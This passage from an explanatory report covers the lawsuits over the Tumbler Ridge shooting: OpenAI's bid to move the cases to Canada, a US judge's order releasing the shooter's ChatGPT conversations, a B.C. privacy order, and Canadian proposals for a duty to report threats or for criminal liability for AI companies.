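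OpenAI also wants the cases to move to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises its argument that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could give evidence are there, beyond the reach of a Californian court. Capriel's *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026) describes the province's response that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. The review records can show what OpenAI knew and why it didn't call, and the Canadian witnesses can help establish whether a call would have changed anything. Corley will hear the arguments on 17 December.

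On 3 December the judge rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the exchanges. OpenAI had warned that disclosure might harm the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. She let the parties black out instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and set 8 December for filing the other passages publicly, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

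British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately seeking records for an investigation into how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour. The commissioner first requested the records in February and issued a binding order in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has challenged the order in the province's Supreme Court.

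### Proposals for Canadian law

Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation in February unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, and Solomon did not rule out a legal duty to report threats to the police. In September Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology. She argued that a person who encourages or aids a crime can face prosecution, and that AI companies should not be exempt.

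These proposals would affect reviewers differently. A duty to report could encourage companies to refer doubtful cases, as the US duty to report child abuse material does. Criminal liability for what a chatbot tells its users would put more pressure on the company to change the chatbot's answers, and might not affect referrals. Geist prefers transparency to compulsory reporting. That approach would let the company set its own threshold for referral but expose it to public criticism. For this to work, the company would have to disclose its criteria, who makes the final decision, how often that person overrules the reviewers, and what the police found.
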